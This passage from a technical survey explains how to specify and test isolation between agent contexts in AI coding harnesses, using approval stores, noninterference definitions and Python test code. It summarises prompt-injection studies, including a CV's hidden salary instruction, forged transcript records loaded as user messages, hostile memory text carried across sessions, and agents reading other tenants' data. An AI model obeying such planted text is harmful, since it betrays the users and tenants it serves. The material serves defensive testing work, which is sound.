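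His repair, which follows earlier work by Haigh and Young, keeps an operation if later operations form a permitted chain from it to the observer. It keeps `approve(P, x)` because a spawn follows it, and removes `approve(P, y)` because none does. The shortened sequence gives "allow" and "ask", the same as the full one, so the design passes. The version with fresh lookups correctly fails, because it returns "allow" for y in the full sequence and "ask" in the shortened one.

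Rushby's example is an encryption device that may pass messages to a network only through its encryption unit or a bypass for message headers. He points out that specifying what those two components must do is a separate problem. Spawn also needs its own specification, because once it has run, the policy permits anything P did beforehand to affect A. A spawn that copied P's private notes along with the approvals would satisfy the policy, so the builder needs a separate requirement that spawn copy only approvals.

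If sibling contexts A and B share a parent P, and A reports to P before P writes B's instructions, A's findings can reach B. Most designs intend this. Rushby shows that ordered security labels can express exactly the transitive policies, those in which u ⇝ v and v ⇝ w always imply u ⇝ w. Labels alone therefore can't let A inform P and P inform B without also letting A inform B directly. Allowing A to inform B only through P requires an explicit step that changes the label.

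Permissions can also change during a run. Goguen and Meseguer handle this by attaching a condition to each rule, which may refer to everything that has happened so far. In their example, a user's command must have no effect until someone authorized to do so gives the user the ability to use it. If the user issues the command both before and after that, only the second may have an effect. Another condition covers taking the ability away. A harness in which a parent can grant or revoke a tool after the spawn needs such conditional rules.

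### Declassification and endorsement

Declassification is the deliberate release of secret data. A declassification policy must specify *what* the system may release, and a small change lets the two-run form express this. Pandey and colleagues consider a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. They write D for the part of the secret data that the purpose authorises, here the free or busy status of each slot. Two runs must then produce the same disclosure whenever they agree on the ordinary inputs *and on D*. If the runs differ only in why a slot is busy, with a job interview in one and a team meeting in the other, the assistant must offer the same times in both.

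Suppose the example store shows every context the total number of commands approved across the service, and let D be that total. The reviewer compares a run where A approved x with a run where A approved y, and B must see the same thing in both. The relaxed claim doesn't compare a run where A approved x with one where A approved nothing, because their totals differ. This weakens the check, since the original counterexample to the faulty store was such a pair. The faulty store still fails, because B's request for x gets "allow" when A approved x and "ask" when A approved y. But if D is carelessly chosen to be the full set of approved commands, no remaining pair of runs will expose the faulty store. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that choosing D for a realistic workflow can take considerable human judgement.

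Endorsement means treating untrusted data as trusted. In an approval system, the natural endorsement is a person's decision. A subagent's request to run x is untrusted text, and it may lead to an entry in the store only if a person sees the command and approves it. In a close precedent from Goguen and Meseguer, the commands that change permissions affect anyone only when a designated security officer uses them. The corresponding rule for a harness is that only a person's answer to an approval prompt may add an approval, except when spawn copies approvals. A formal model needs an explicit endorsement operation. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a small programming language for modelling agents, which includes a controlled form of this operation.

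The policy for the extended store then looks like this:

| Influence | Policy |
|---|---|
| P's approvals before the spawn, on the child's answers | Permitted through spawn |
| P's approvals after the spawn, on the child's answers | Forbidden |
| One child's approvals, on its sibling's answers | Forbidden |
| A child's report, on P's next prompt | Permitted |
| A child's report, on the approval store | Forbidden without a person's approval |

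### Where the language model fits

These definitions don't include a language model. To add one, we can follow *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) and treat the model's reply as a sample from a distribution that depends only on the prompt the harness built. Under this assumption, context A can affect B's model only through B's prompt.

This argument assumes, for now, that the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. In two runs that differ only in A's activity, B's first prompt is the same, so B's model gives the same reply and requests the same operation. If the harness satisfies noninterference, it returns the same answer, so B's next prompt is also the same. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the first difference in B's context, if any, must come from the harness. This holds for any such model, including one that an attacker controls completely.

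Real language models usually sample their replies, so two runs can differ by chance. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) models a similar case, an article-reviewing system in which an editor who sees the same reviews in two runs may decide differently. This difference violates plain noninterference even though no secret influenced the decision.

One remedy, generalized noninterference, constrains only which runs are possible. It requires that for any two runs, there is a third that combines A's inputs from the first with everything B does and sees in the second. This is too weak for approvals because it ignores probabilities. Suppose a store returns "allow" to B 99% of the time if A has approved the command and 1% of the time otherwise. Both answers are always possible, so the store meets the requirement, even though B can learn a great deal from one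 request.

Probabilistic noninterference compares the chances themselves. For every possible observation o, any two activities a and a′ of A, and any fixed inputs b to B,

Pr[obs_B = o | a, b] = Pr[obs_B = o | a′, b].

In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) define a version of the claim with a tolerance δ. For every pair of secrets and every surrounding situation, the distance between the two distributions must be at most δ. With δ = 0, the distributions must be identical.

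A sampled claim is hard to check from outside. Pandey and colleagues prove that no monitor can decide it from a single run, and that even comparing many runs yields only statistical evidence. A harness test can avoid this problem by using a scripted model, which returns chosen replies. The store is deterministic, so its answers must then match exactly.

Choices that a specification leaves open need similar care, because an implementation can make them depend on a secret. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a requirement that restricts only which outputs are possible. An implementation that always outputs the secret bit also meets the specification, but it leaks the secret. A specification that lets the store return "ask" at any time as a precaution has the same weakness, because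 an implementation could ask B again only when A is active, which would reveal A's activity to B.

### Runs that never finish

Most definitions of noninterference compare only runs that finish. Chong (2024), in *Language-Based Security*, distinguishes the termination-insensitive version, which assumes that an observer ignores a run that never ends, from the termination-sensitive version, which requires that either both runs finish with the same visible results or neither finishes.

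The weaker version is popular because it is easier to enforce. *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, by Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, explains that this version lets a checker accept loops whose ending may depend on secret data. The stricter version requires the checker to reject such loops or prove that they end. The paper also corrects the common assumption that whether a program stops can reveal only one bit. A program that prints each number from 0 upward and hangs when it reaches a secret number reveals the whole number to anyone watching its output.

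Integrity is also at risk, because untrusted data can affect a program's timing or termination just as secret data can (*Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow*, 2011). If A hangs a harness process that B shares, B's agent stops working. A claim that ignores termination would not count this as interference, so a reviewer should either treat "no answer within 30 seconds" as something B observes or state that the claim excludes termination.

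A full claim for the original two-context store could read as follows:

> The answers that B receives do not depend on A's operations or on approvals saved for A. This holds for any approvals saved at the start, any sequence of operations and any replies from the models. The same is true with A and B swapped. The claim does not cover timing, or runs in which the store never answers.

### Whether noninterference is too strong

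Some agent security researchers consider noninterference the wrong goal. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) calls it "too strong for LLM agents" because any token (a word or piece of a word) may weakly affect every later one. If labels follow every such influence, they soon mark nearly the whole prompt as untrusted or secret, and the harness blocks useful work.

Their alternative, Geometric Information Flow (GIF), measures how much influence one passage of a prompt has on the output. It slightly perturbs the numbers that represent the passage inside the model and estimates how much information about the perturbation the output carries. Near the original prompt, GIF approximates the model by a linear channel with random noise, whose capacity is ½ log det(I + τAAᵀ), where the matrix A describes how strongly the output responds and τ sets the size of the perturbation. In one example,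 a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. GIF estimates that the hidden instruction has 82 bits of influence on the recommendation, compared with 27 for the employer's system prompt and 16 for the rest.

On three agent benchmarks, the method found nearly all the harmful flows. Štorek and colleagues also have a computer-checked proof that their measure bounds the true local flow under certain regularity assumptions. The proof covers only small perturbations around one prompt, so a low score does not guarantee that quite different text in the same place would have had no effect.

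Li and colleagues are also cautious, though they do not call noninterference too strong. They use it as a yardstick and describe it as "not a property we claim". Their example is an email skill, an add-on whose code always sends whatever text the model writes. The skill's instructions might tell the model to use a fixed template, which is harmless, or to copy in a password. The code is the same in both cases, so inspecting it cannot establish that secrets will not leak. Comparing two runs would require a model of how the agent behaves in both, for any text an attacker might supply. Their system, PACE, instead checks each tool call just before it runs, and its guarantees cover only the data paths and effects that it represents.

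Both objections concern secrets and hostile text inside *one* prompt. Isolation between contexts is a weaker requirement. If the harness puts nothing from A into B's prompt, B's model has no text from A to be influenced by, however much the tokens in that prompt affect one another. The approval store is an even easier case. Its code describes exactly how both runs behave, which Li and colleagues lack for the email skill, so noninterference is a realistic requirement there.

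The reply fails wherever the harness combines contexts on purpose. When a parent reads reports from A and B in one prompt, nobody can expect its answer to be independent of A's report. The policy permits that flow, so noninterference does not restrict it. A measure like GIF could help a builder judge how much a given report influenced the parent's next action.

Another way to weaken the claim is to compare the agent with a reference system whose leaks are acceptable. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a basic version, in which the reference must be able to distinguish any two secrets that the agent's behaviour distinguishes. Suppose the reference takes one guess at a password and replies whether it is right, while a hijacked agent also sends the password itself. For any two passwords, some guess lets the reference tell them apart, so the agent passes even though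 it leaks the whole password. The stricter "uniform" version fixes the reference's input before the secrets are chosen. The reference then cannot distinguish two passwords that both differ from its fixed guess, but the hijacked agent can, so it fails.

### Data isolation as a check on each action

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a related property called data isolation, which applies to one action at a time. The check identifies every source and every destination of an argument that an agent sends in a tool call, and a permission graph must allow each source to send data to each destination. If an assistant stores User A's grocery budget in one session and mentions it to User B in another, the source is A and the destination is B, and the graph does not allow A to send data to B.

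This definition is closer to something a harness could enforce on a live request, because checking it doesn't require a second run. However, the harness must know where each piece of text came from. Siu and colleagues assume an ideal function that provides this information and say that real systems can only approximate it.

The faulty approval store satisfies data isolation but violates noninterference. When B's agent runs x without a prompt, the command comes from B's own context and nothing in its arguments comes from A. Every source has permission, so the action passes the data-isolation check. A's approval removed the prompt, but the prompt is not part of any argument. A reviewer who adopts data isolation as the whole claim would therefore approve this store, even though it fails on the two-step sequence `approve(A, x)`, `run(B, x)`.

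Siu and colleagues point out that benchmarks typically reset the agent's context between tasks, so these benchmarks cannot detect leaks from one session into the next, like the grocery budget leak.

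## Checking isolation with example-based regression tests

An example-based test becomes a regression test when it is kept in the suite, so that it fails if a later change brings the fault back. The two-run comparison can be written directly as such a test, which runs B alone, runs B again after A has acted, and compares everything B received in each run.

Both runs use a scripted model, so chance differences between replies can't affect the comparison. The script can also request a specific command that might expose a fault, which a real model might never request. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes the same approach for agents in general, combining fixed replies with recorded traces and automatic checks, although its evaluation is only qualitative.

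### A paired test for the approval store

The example approval store needs a small harness in which each prompt contains the user's message and the context's earlier answers, and each model reply names a command to run.

```python
def scripted(*replies):
    remaining = iter(replies)
    return lambda prompt: next(remaining)

class Harness:
    def __init__(self, store, models):
        self.store, self.models = store, models
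        self.prompts = {c: [] for c in models}
        self.answers = {c: [] for c in models}

    def step(self, c, message):
        prompt = (message, *self.answers[c])
        self.prompts[c].append(prompt)
        command = self.models[c](prompt)
        self.answers[c].append(self.store.run(c, command))

def what_b_gets(key, a_acts):
    store = ApprovalStore(key)
    h = Harness(store, {"A": scripted("x"), "B": scripted("x", "y")})
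    if a_acts:
        store.approve("A", "x")
        h.step("A", "run the tests")
        assert h.answers["A"] == ["allow"]    # A's approval took effect
    h.step("B", "run the tests")
    h.step("B", "carry on")
    saved = {cmd for cmd in ("x", "y")
             if store.key("B", cmd) in store.approved}
    return h.answers["B"], h.prompts["B"], saved

repaired_key = lambda context, command: (context, command)

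def test_a_does_not_change_b(key=repaired_key):
    alone = what_b_gets(key, a_acts=False)
    assert alone[0] == ["ask", "ask"]         # B's requests reached the check
    assert what_b_gets(key, a_acts=True) == alone
```

With the repaired key, B has to ask both times in both runs, and the test passes. With the faulty key, A's approval changes B's first answer to "allow". That answer then appears in B's second prompt, and the saved approvals that apply to B now include x.

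A test can catch more leaks by comparing B's answers, prompts and stored approvals across the two runs. If A approved y and B's script asked only for x, B's answers and prompts would match, but the leaked approval for y would still be in the store. A tool result sent to the wrong client would change B's prompts but not the approvals.

The other two assertions stop the test from passing when nothing happened. For example, if a typo left A idle, the two runs would be identical whether or not the store isolated A from B. A full suite also needs the same test with A and B swapped.

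A companion test checks that the permitted flow from parent to child still works. It uses a store with the `spawn` operation added.

```python
class SpawningStore(ApprovalStore):
    def spawn(self, parent, child):
        self.approved |= {(child, cmd) for ctx, cmd in self.approved
                          if ctx == parent}

def test_spawn_copies_only_current_approvals():
    store = SpawningStore(repaired_key)
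    store.spawn("P", "B")                     # nothing to copy yet
    store.approve("P", "x")
    store.spawn("P", "A")
    store.approve("P", "y")
    assert store.run("A", "x") == "allow"
    assert store.run("A", "y") == "ask"
    assert store.run("B", "x") == "ask"
```

In a real harness, this test should start the child through the tool that agents use and continue past the first prompt, because OpenCode's subagents lost their inherited permission at that point.

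### How a passing suite can mislead

A suite might have two tests, one that approves x for A and checks that A can run it, and one that starts with an empty store and checks that B has to ask for approval. Both pass on the faulty store because neither test has two contexts in the same store. Yet together they run every line of the store's code and both outcomes of its only decision, so a coverage report would show 100%.

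A developer may also replace the permission layer with a stand-in that returns "allow" or "ask" on demand. This tests how the harness handles each decision, but not whether the decision was right for B, because the code that looks up the approval never runs. An isolation test should use the real code for everything between the scripted tool call and the decision.

Regression tests often start from a bug report and cover only the path in that report. OpenClaw's first `session_status` fault let callers reach another session by its key. A test for that path alone would have kept passing while callers could still reach the session by its session ID. This mistake is possible in many harnesses. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found that 152 had several routes to similar authority,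 where a control on one might not cover another. They recorded what the repositories contain and did not confirm any vulnerabilities, but their finding is a good reason to run each paired test once for every route in the inventory.

Researchers make the same mistake. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) tested whether agents could read the data of another tenant (a separate customer on a shared service). Agents could do so in 12 trials of one design, but the study's first detector found only 5 of them. It looked for a session file in an unexpected place, and the agents in the other 7 trials took a different route. The test rig also kept all the session files in one directory, and some agents used a file from a neighbouring trial. The researchers had to find those records by their timestamps and exclude them.

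### What developers test in practice

In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how thoroughly developers test ten widely used open-source agents. They focused on harness code that depends on the model's replies, such as code that reads a tool call or decides whether to run it. To find this code, they built an analysis tool that follows the reply from every model call through assignments, stored fields and function calls, marking the code that uses it. The tool also marks code that runs only because of a decision based on a reply, and it continues until it finds nothing new. On average, the marked code made up 22% of an agent's lines and 32% of its branches, which are the possible outcomes of its decisions.

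The agents' own tests ran 44.27% of those lines and 41.18% of those branches on average. Because a test can run a line without checking what it does, Xiong and colleagues also used mutation testing, in which a tool plants small faults, called mutants, in the code one at a time. The average mutation score, which is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail, was 33.60%.

| Agent | Lines run | Branches run | Mutation score |
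|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.8% | 83.1% | 70.9% |
| Roo Code | 68.1% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| OpenClaw | 56.7% | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| OpenHands | 54.9% | 53.4% | 41.7% |
| Aider | 53.9% | 48.9% | 35.1% |
| Browser Use | 28.3% | 25.5% | 25.2% |
| SWE-agent | 44.8% | 44.2% | 24.1% |
| PR-Agent | 27.1% | 25.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT Researcher | 10.7% | 11.5% | 4.5% |
| RD-Agent | 5.4% | 6.7% | 3.6% |

All ten projects use stand-ins for the model. Kimi Code's developers also share a set of helpers that build valid replies, replay whole exchanges and imitate the servers around the agent. OpenClaw's stand-ins are less organised, and Xiong and colleagues think this makes it harder to set up the varied situations needed to test deeper code.

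They then classified 700 of the decisions in this code by purpose. Tests covered every outcome for 38% of the decisions that handle tool actions, but for only 14% of those that control orchestration (how the agent's work is coordinated). For 63% of the orchestration decisions, tests covered no outcome. Several of OpenClaw's isolation faults concerned how agents start and steer one another, so orchestration is probably where isolation tests are most needed.

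Of the types of decision, permission checks had the best coverage, and tests tried every outcome for 15 of the 30. Xiong and colleagues suggest that this is because a test can easily mock the policy's answer. If so, the figure is weak evidence about isolation, because a test that mocks the answer can't catch the policy using an approval from the wrong context.

### Tests written by a language model

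Xiong and colleagues also built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for harness code that the existing tests don't run. The model is told to use realistic set-ups, such as tool calls with all their required fields, and can look up definitions in the agent's code. Its tests exposed 43 of 250 past bugs, while those from the best general-purpose test generator exposed 2. The HarnessTester run cost $77.58, or $1.80 per bug exposed.

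HarnessTester found 122 bugs in recent versions of the agents, targeting 100 functions in each codebase. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 of the new ones when the paper appeared. One new bug in Browser Use left passwords and other secrets unredacted in the saved history if they were inside a nested list. Generating the tests cost $81.64 in total, not counting the time researchers spent inspecting every failure by hand. Some failures in the trial on past bugs were false alarms, for instance because a test left out a field that real tool calls always have.

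The paper doesn't report how many of the 122 bugs crossed between contexts. HarnessTester also selects its targets by coverage, which would not lead it back to the faulty approval store once the two misleading tests above had covered the store completely.

Mutation testing is more useful for checking isolation if someone introduces the right fault. With one edit that removes the context from the repaired store's key, the paired test fails but the two misleading tests still pass. For each row of the inventory, a reviewer can likewise remove whatever is supposed to separate the contexts and check that a test fails.

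### Rules that can become tests

Joshi's paper can help a developer decide which examples to write. It lists 30 design decisions from a desktop harness called Crewroom and breaks them into 83 testable clauses. Three of the decisions directly concern approvals.

The harness must save a standing grant, Joshi's term for a lasting approval, only in a file that the model cannot write to in any mode, and must show the person what the grant covers before saving it. The test tries to write to that file in every mode, with every file tool and from a sandboxed shell, and every attempt must fail. A grant to leave the sandbox must match the command exactly. The test for this saves such a grant, changes one byte of the command and checks that the harness requests approval again.

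In an unwatched turn, nobody is there to approve actions, so the harness must immediately refuse any that need approval. The test starts the same action from a person's message, an automatic message and another agent's message, and only the first may produce an approval request. Joshi suggests running the automatic case once after a watched turn and once after an unwatched one, which would catch a harness that carries the person's authority over into the next turn.

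Approval matching links each answer to the request it belongs to. If the harness keeps only one "current request", a person's "yes" can approve a request they never saw. Giving each request its own identifier avoids this. The test opens two requests, answers the second by its identifier, then sends the same answer again and checks that the harness refuses it. If the person stops the turn while a request is open, a later "allow" must also fail.

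Joshi checks the tests by planting one-line mistakes in a throwaway copy of the harness. If a mistake makes no test fail, a scenario is missing. In one trial, swapping the order of two parallel tool results made 20 recorded scenarios fail. This method works only for tests that run. Crewroom's engine has two modes, and for a time the default test command ran the tests for only one, so tests for the other failed unnoticed while every check that ran passed. Joshi therefore recommends comparing the number of tests that exist with the number that ran.

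The catalogue comes from one author and one private harness. Joshi marks 56 of the clauses as tested there, 12 as believed and 15 as open, and has not published the scripted model or the scenarios. Joshi alone scored the harness against the paper's 30-item checklist: 11 items held, 14 did not and 5 were not tested. The untested items included approval requests, because the assessment ran in a mode that never asks a person for approval. The paper does not cover use by several people at once, so a builder who needs to separate users such as Ana and Ben will have to write those rules.

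### Testing agents from the outside

A reviewer without the source code can still test a harness by replacing the model with a program that issues the harness's own tool calls. This shows what the harness blocks regardless of what a model would choose. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Ring-0 by Default* with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They also tested the harnesses with real models, usually in five runs for each setting. Each run started in a fresh container and could have up to three stages, such as writing a file, resuming the session and reading the file back.

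They judged the results by inspecting the container's files and processes. This exposed a failure in Claude Code's tool for stopping a background task, which reported success while the process kept running. They also counted an action as blocked only if they had confirmed that the agent attempted it. In another experiment, Claude Code's real model never tried to reach a forbidden internal host, so the absence of a connection didn't show that anything would have blocked it. In scripted runs, a shell command reached the host under all three harnesses.

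Several of the tests checked what carried over from one session to the next. Under all three harnesses, text that an agent wrote to a memory file reappeared in the model's input in the next session, and a note in the user-level file appeared in every project. Deleting the file did not remove the copy in the session transcript. When Li and colleagues added a forged record to a saved transcript and resumed the session, all three harnesses loaded the record as a user message in all eight runs of each. The permission mode, by contrast, did not carry over when a session resumed.

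In all 45 runs, subagents could write outside the workspace exactly when their parents could. Whether that is a fault depends on the policy, as with the memory notes. The small number of repeats also limits what the real-model results establish. Even when something happens in five out of five runs, the 95% confidence interval for its rate extends down to 57%.

### Keeping state between stages

Most test frameworks encourage developers to start every case with clean state, which keeps tests from disturbing each other but also hides faults that depend on state from an earlier session. The paired test above builds a new store for each run, so it would miss a harness that looks up approvals saved in an earlier session by command alone. To catch that fault, the test has to approve x for A, shut the harness down, restart it with the same files and then run B.

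Safety benchmarks that reset an agent's context between tasks have the same gap. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a legal assistant that learns the identity of a sealed witness on Monday and reveals it to an attorney from a different case team on Friday. Within Friday's session alone, the agent appears helpful. They propose making a single test span several sessions.

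A clean start is still reasonable when a benchmark measures something other than isolation. *EvoRiskBench* (2026) gives each run a disposable container so that session state can't affect the next one. Its unattended runs also skip approval prompts, so they couldn't show an approval carrying over between runs even without the reset. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) resets only part of the state. Its second task gets a new session, container and home folder but keeps the first task's workspace, so anything that carries over must have passed through the workspace files.

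*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) extended this idea to 328 cases and seven harnesses. The cases cover memory, skills, tool servers, memories that become skills, subagents, session summaries and shared files. In a typical case, the harness stores hostile text during one stage, and the test checks whether that text causes a violation after a harmless request in a later stage. *HarnessSafe* records how far each attempt gets, from no contact with the hostile text (N0), through reading it back after the boundary (N3), to a confirmed violation (N5).

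Their control experiment is close to a two-run comparison. Using Claude Code with the model Claude Haiku 4.5, they repeated 279 cases with one element changed at a time:

| Change | Cases ending in a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8% |
| Harmless text in place of the hostile text | 0.4% |
| Nothing kept between stages | 2.5% |
| Stored text removed before the later request | 1.8% |
| No later request | 0.0% |

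The violation rate fell from 25.8% to 0.4% when only the source text changed and the later task stayed the same, which is good evidence that the earlier text caused the violations.

The violation rate depends on both the harness's behaviour and the model's. GPT-5.6-Sol produced violations in 4.0% of its scored cases under Codex CLI and 16.9% under Claude Code, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced them in 1.3% under Claude Code. N3 is the more useful threshold for isolation because by then the harness has already carried text across the boundary, even if the model later ignores it. *HarnessSafe* also ran every agent with the most permissive settings that work without a person, so its results don't show whether approvals stay separate.

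### What a passing test establishes, and what it costs

If the paired test passes, it shows only that A's approval of x did not change what B received when B then asked for x and y, in this version of the code and starting from an empty store. In the store that holds at most 100 approvals, A has to approve 100 commands before B loses one, so a test with a single approval misses the problem. A developer who knows about the limit can write a test for it in a few minutes. Finding cases nobody has thought of would require a test that generates its own sequences of operations.

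The first paired test takes only about 40 lines for the example store, and most of them are reusable. Testing a whole harness takes much more code. Joshi counts 1,126 test files for Crewroom, and the part of the suite that records the harness's behaviour takes about four minutes to run.

Much of the upkeep goes into making runs repeatable. Joshi replaces the clock, fixes the random numbers and sorts the results of parallel calls by call identifier, because the calls can finish in a different order each time. A paired test needs the same treatment. But unlike a test that compares a prompt with a saved copy, it doesn't need updating whenever someone rewords the prompt, because the same code produces both prompts.

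Some differences between test runs look like noise but may be leaks. If the harness numbers its sessions in order, B may be session 1 when it runs alone and session 2 after A has started. A developer can make the test pass by ignoring the number, but if B can see it, B can tell that another session exists. Developers have to state in the isolation claim whether that counts as a leak before they exclude the number from the comparison.

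## Checking isolation with property-based tests

A property-based test defines a rule that should hold for every input, and a library generates inputs to try to find one that breaks the rule. For isolation, the input is a sequence of operations in contexts A and B, and the rule is that deleting A's operations never changes B's answers.

### How the test works

Hypothesis, a Python library for this kind of testing, can check the example store in about 20 lines:

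```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

operations = st.tuples(st.sampled_from(["approve", "run"]),
                       st.sampled_from(["A", "B"]),
                       st.sampled_from(["x", "y", "z", "v", "w"]))

def answers_to_b(key, sequence):
    store, answers = ApprovalStore(key), []
    for operation, context, command in sequence:
        answer = getattr(store, operation)(context, command)
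        if (operation, context) == ("run", "B"):
            answers.append(answer)
    return answers

def a_changes_b(key, sequence):
    without_a = [step for step in sequence if step[1] != "A"]
    return answers_to_b(key, sequence) != answers_to_b(key, without_a)

@given(st.lists(operations))
def test_isolation(sequence):
    assert not a_changes_b(repaired_key, sequence)
```

Each test goes through the same steps:

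1. The generator, which is the part that produces inputs, makes up a sequence of operations for both contexts.
2. The test runs the sequence on a new store and records B's answers.
3. It deletes A's operations and runs the rest on another new store.
4. If B's answers differ, Hypothesis shrinks the sequence. It tries smaller versions, keeps any that still fail, and stops when it can't find a smaller failure.

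With the faulty key, the first failure might be a dozen operations long, most of them irrelevant. Shrinking should reduce it to `approve(A, x)`, `run(B, x)`. Removing either one makes the test pass, so a developer can see at once what went wrong.

The suite needs a second property to check that approvals work. This property requires `run(c, x)` to return "allow" exactly when the sequence contains an earlier `approve(c, x)`. If the store also has `spawn`, step 3 has to use Rushby's deletion rule instead of plain deletion.

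### Why the generator matters

Suppose each test has one approval for A and one request from B, and the generator picks each command at random from 1,000. A test exposes the fault in the store only when the two commands match, which happens in one test in 1,000. Hypothesis draws 100 inputs by default (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*). The chance that 100 such tests find the fault is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. With five commands instead of 1,000, each test has a one-in-five chance of finding it, and the probability that all 100 miss it is about 2 in 10 billion.

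Another remedy is to have the test compare every saved approval that applies to B, not only the answers B happened to request. A's first approval then exposes the fault, however many commands there are.

A small set of commands can also hide faults. Two contexts and five commands allow only 10 different approvals, so the store that holds at most 100 approvals and discards the oldest never fills up, and no number of tests would find that fault. The developer could generate long sequences with hundreds of commands, but it is easier to make the limit a setting and test with a limit of 1. Then `approve(B, x)`, `approve(A, x)`, `run(B, x)` is enough to show A displacing B's approval.

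Many generated sequences can't expose an isolation failure. With two contexts, two commands and five random operations, 44% of sequences contain no approval for A or no request from B. The developer can count these sequences and exclude them when judging how much was tested.

### Trying every small case

A program can test every sequence of steps if there are few enough. For example, two operations, two contexts and two commands give eight possible steps, so there are 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences of five steps.

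```python
from itertools import product

steps = list(product(["approve", "run"], ["A", "B"], ["x", "y"]))
for length in range(1, 6):
    for sequence in product(steps, repeat=length):
        assert not a_changes_b(repaired_key, sequence)
```

With the faulty key, this loop fails at length two. It tries shorter sequences first, so the failing sequence needs no shrinking. Of the 64 sequences of length two, 2 reveal A's influence on B. At length five, 5,856 do, or about 18%.

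For the repaired key, the loop shows that no sequence of up to five operations on these names lets A change B's answers. This result extends to more commands only if the code treats all commands alike, for example by only checking whether two of them are equal. The number of sequences to check also grows quickly, reaching nearly 1.9 million at length five with a third context and a third command.

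### How quickly random tests find planted faults

The most detailed measurements come from *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (Hriţcu, Hughes and colleagues, 2013) and its extension under the same title (Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues, 2014). Both papers use QuickCheck, the Haskell library that introduced property-based testing, to test the design of small abstract machines. These machines label every number as secret or public and are supposed to keep secrets out of public results, whatever program they run.

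The first machine has seven instructions: push, pop, load, store, add, halt, and one that does nothing. A later version adds jumps, calls and returns. The researchers planted faults one at a time, such as an addition rule that marks the sum of a secret and a public number as public, and measured how long QuickCheck took to find each.

A test case is a pair of programs that differ only in their secret numbers. Two programs generated separately would almost never form such a pair, so the generator creates one program and varies its secrets to get the other. Shrinking has to change both programs in the same way so that they still differ only in their secrets. For one fault, shrinking reduced failing programs of 20 to 40 instructions to four. The approval-store test avoids the problem of mismatched pairs by deriving its second run from the first.

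Better generators made an enormous difference:

| How the generator builds programs | Steps before stopping | Time to find the addition fault | Time to find a loading fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks instructions uniformly | 0.47 | 83 s | Not found in 5 min |
| Picks useful instructions more often | 2.69 | 5.3 s | Not found in 5 min |
| Adds sequences that make sense together | 3.86 | 0.56 s | 73 s |
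| Also prefers valid memory addresses | 4.22 | 0.03 s | 2.3 s |
| Runs the program while building it and avoids crashes | 11.60 | 0.0009 s | 0.004 s |

Uniformly random programs mostly crashed immediately, usually because they tried to take a number from an empty stack. The last generator ran about a seventh as many tests per second as the first, but found the addition fault roughly 95,000 times faster. The equivalent for a harness is a generator that tracks which sessions exist and which approval requests are open, so that it doesn't waste tests answering requests nobody has made.

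Hriţcu and colleagues then kept good generators and changed the property. The end-to-end form compares what a public observer sees when both programs have halted. The lockstep form compares the public states throughout the two runs, skipping the stretches where a secret determines which instruction comes next. The single-step form starts from any two states that look alike to the observer and executes one instruction. These are the times for the version with jumps and calls, which had 14 planted faults:

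| Property | Average over all faults | Hardest fault for the end-to-end form |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, final memory only | No average, one fault not found | Not found in 5 min |
| End-to-end, whole public state | 6.8 s | 52 s |
| The same, from varied starting states | 1.5 s | 16 s |
| Lockstep | 0.22 s | 1.8 s |
| Single-step, simple generator | 0.19 s | 0.03 s |
| Single-step, very small states | 0.002 s | 0.0004 s |

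For the approval store, a single-step test starts with two stores that hold the same approvals for B and any approvals for A. One operation by A must not change B's approvals. The same operation by B in both stores must produce the same answer and leave B with the same approvals in both. Together these checks imply noninterference for whole sequences of operations, though this implication needs a proof. The test can also find the capacity fault without a random sequence that happens to include 100 approvals, because the generator can start from a full store.

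The faster forms require more from the tester, who has to define when two states look alike. Hriţcu and colleagues call this the most creative part of a full security proof. The generator may also produce states that the real system could never reach, which leads to false alarms. And if the generator leaves out a starting state, a single-step test never examines what follows from it.

This weakness showed up on a second, more realistic machine, which has registers and lets programs allocate memory as they run. The basic end-to-end form missed many of the machine's planted faults in five minutes of testing, while the lockstep form found them all. Hriţcu and colleagues later proved noninterference for the machine with the proof assistant Coq. In doing so, they found no errors in the machine's rules, but they found a serious flaw in their definition of when two stacks look alike, which testing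 had missed because of a mistake in the stack generator. They also devised a multi-step form, which applies the single-step checks along a whole run. It is less sensitive to gaps in the generator and found the faults in 0.06 seconds on average.

### Fuzzing for leaks

Like a property-based test, a fuzzer runs code on many generated inputs, but it typically runs a whole program for hours, and it creates new inputs by changing the ones that reached new code. Most fuzzers look for crashes. *Hyperfuzzing* (Blackwell, Becker and Clark, 2023) introduces LeakFuzzer, which looks for violations of noninterference instead.

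LeakFuzzer splits each input into a public and a secret part. It stores a short fingerprint of each output, indexed by the public part of the input, so it can compare each run with every earlier run that had the same public input. A harness tester can use the same method by fixing B's operations, running them alongside many different activities for A, and checking that B's record is always the same.

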